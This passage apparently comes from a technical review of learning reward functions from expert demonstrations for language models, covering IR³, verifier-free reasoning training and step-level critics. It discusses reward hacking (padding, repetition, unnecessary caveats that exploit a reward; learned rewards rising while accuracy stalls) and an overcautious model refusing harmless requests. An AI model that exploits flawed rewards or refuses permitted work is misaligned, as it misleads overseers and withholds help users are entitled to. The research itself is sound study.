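π_E(y | x) = π_0(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

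where y is a complete answer to prompt x, π_E is the expert, π_0 is the baseline, and β controls how far training could move the model from the baseline. For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the expert and four from the baseline, then trains a reward network to pick out the expert's. The baseline's probabilities and Z(x) cancel out of this calculation. Both models stay fixed, so the reward network doesn't have to follow a moving policy.

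Treating the whole answer as a single action reduces the ambiguity in the reward to one constant per prompt. The reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but its scores cannot be compared across prompts.

Across five known reward models, with three random seeds each, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which contradicts its table. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrasting pairs to 0.89 with 50,000. It also improved as the reward network grew from 24 million to 98 million parameters, then stayed the same at 210 million. These results show no sign of memorisation, but few human experts could supply 50,000 demonstrations.

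In one comparison, a policy retrained from the baseline on the reconstructed reward recovered 94% of the expert's gain in true reward. Fine-tuning directly on the expert's answers recovered 68%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward network, recovered 99%. Learning a reward therefore had no advantage over DPO for reproducing behaviour, but it does produce a reward network that researchers can inspect and edit.

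The retrained policy started from the same baseline that supplied the contrasting answers, so the experiment tested retraining, not transfer to a different model. If neither the baseline nor the expert ever insults the user, the reward network has no examples of insults and could give high scores to a different model that produces them. Further experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B reached correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, but they also reconstructed the reward instead of reusing an existing one on a new model.

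A faithful reconstruction also reproduces the original reward's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers. *IR³* looks for these mistakes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the reward network's internal activity into a small number of active features. The method then flags features that contribute unusually strongly to answers known to exploit the reward. For one reward that favoured length, the flagged features corresponded to padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats.

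Researchers can then retrain the model with a reward that penalises the flagged features. In an overcautious model, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The edited reward was therefore good enough for further training. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of exploitation, so it may miss kinds that nobody has noticed.

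### Learning to reason from expert answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train language models to reason using only questions and expert answers, without a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct). A single network both writes answers and acts as a critic that tries to identify the expert's answer.

Cai and colleagues train a language model against a critic that is trained to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. When the critic judged one answer at a time, its judgments became close to random as the model's answers approached the expert's, as happens with a converged GAIL discriminator. The resulting noisy rewards made training unstable. They therefore show the critic an expert answer and a generated answer together, and allow it to label them a tie. They also keep old answers in a buffer to prevent forgetting.

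With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 41.3% of DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the buffer, 36.9% without the paired comparison and 38.6% without ties. The margins of error, about 1.9 points, come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include variation between training runs. The drop without the buffer fits Sapora and colleagues' finding that old data can help preserve a reward.

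A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 57.5% of the problems, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a verifier and 66.2% for training with a verifier. Its poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 5.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Poetry has no verifier, so Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and the result depends partly on how GPT-5 rates poems.

These scores belong to models trained alongside their critics. Cai and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation performance for each method. In mathematics, choosing that checkpoint presumably relied on a verifier, which would not be available in the settings the method is meant for. They tested the final critic more directly by using it to run a knockout tournament between 16 answers to each problem. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%, so the critic had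 learned something useful about the answers of the model it trained with.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A critic trained on full expert solutions can score individual steps, but it can also learn to recognise the expert's writing style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this by mixing model and expert solutions in the critic's training examples. The positive examples include the model's own solutions when the final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples include solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors added. Comparing final answers comes close to using a verifier when the expert is right and the answers are easy to match, as in school arithmetic.

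AIRL-S, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on correctness more explicitly. According to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), it trains on reasoning examples filtered for correctness and adds a separate outcome reward. A good score from this combination doesn't show how much the learned reward contributed. That paper's method, RAL, learns its reward from reference answers alone.

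Fanconi and colleagues compared critics that score only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy when the critic scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.1%. They suggest that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

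Across three models and three datasets, the best of the three IRL versions beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. This comparison favors IRL, because IRL had three chances in each case and fine-tuning had one.

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the token rewards can locate mistakes by changing one number or operator in a correct solution and looking for the largest drop in reward. With a critic based on Llama3.1-8B that scores every token, the drop was within seven tokens of the error 80.6% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Training also used deliberate errors, which may explain much of this accuracy. A corrupted solution matches the original up to the error, so training labels the shared opening both good and bad, but what follows the error only bad. Real mistakes may be harder to locate, although Fanconi and colleagues show examples where the reward drops at a real mistake.

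They also used the rewards to choose the best of 16 generated answers, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came from the per-token GSM8K reward that had failed badly in training. A reward can therefore be useful for ranking a model's existing answers and still be a poor training target, because training moves the model towards answers that the critic wrongly scores highly.

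The transfer test used the same kind of ranking, with rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B used to choose between answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, often on a different dataset from the one used to learn the reward. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 percentage points, so these rewards had not simply memorised particular solutions. But ranking tests a reward only on answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote, and a new model trained on the frozen reward might find bad answers outside that set that score highly.
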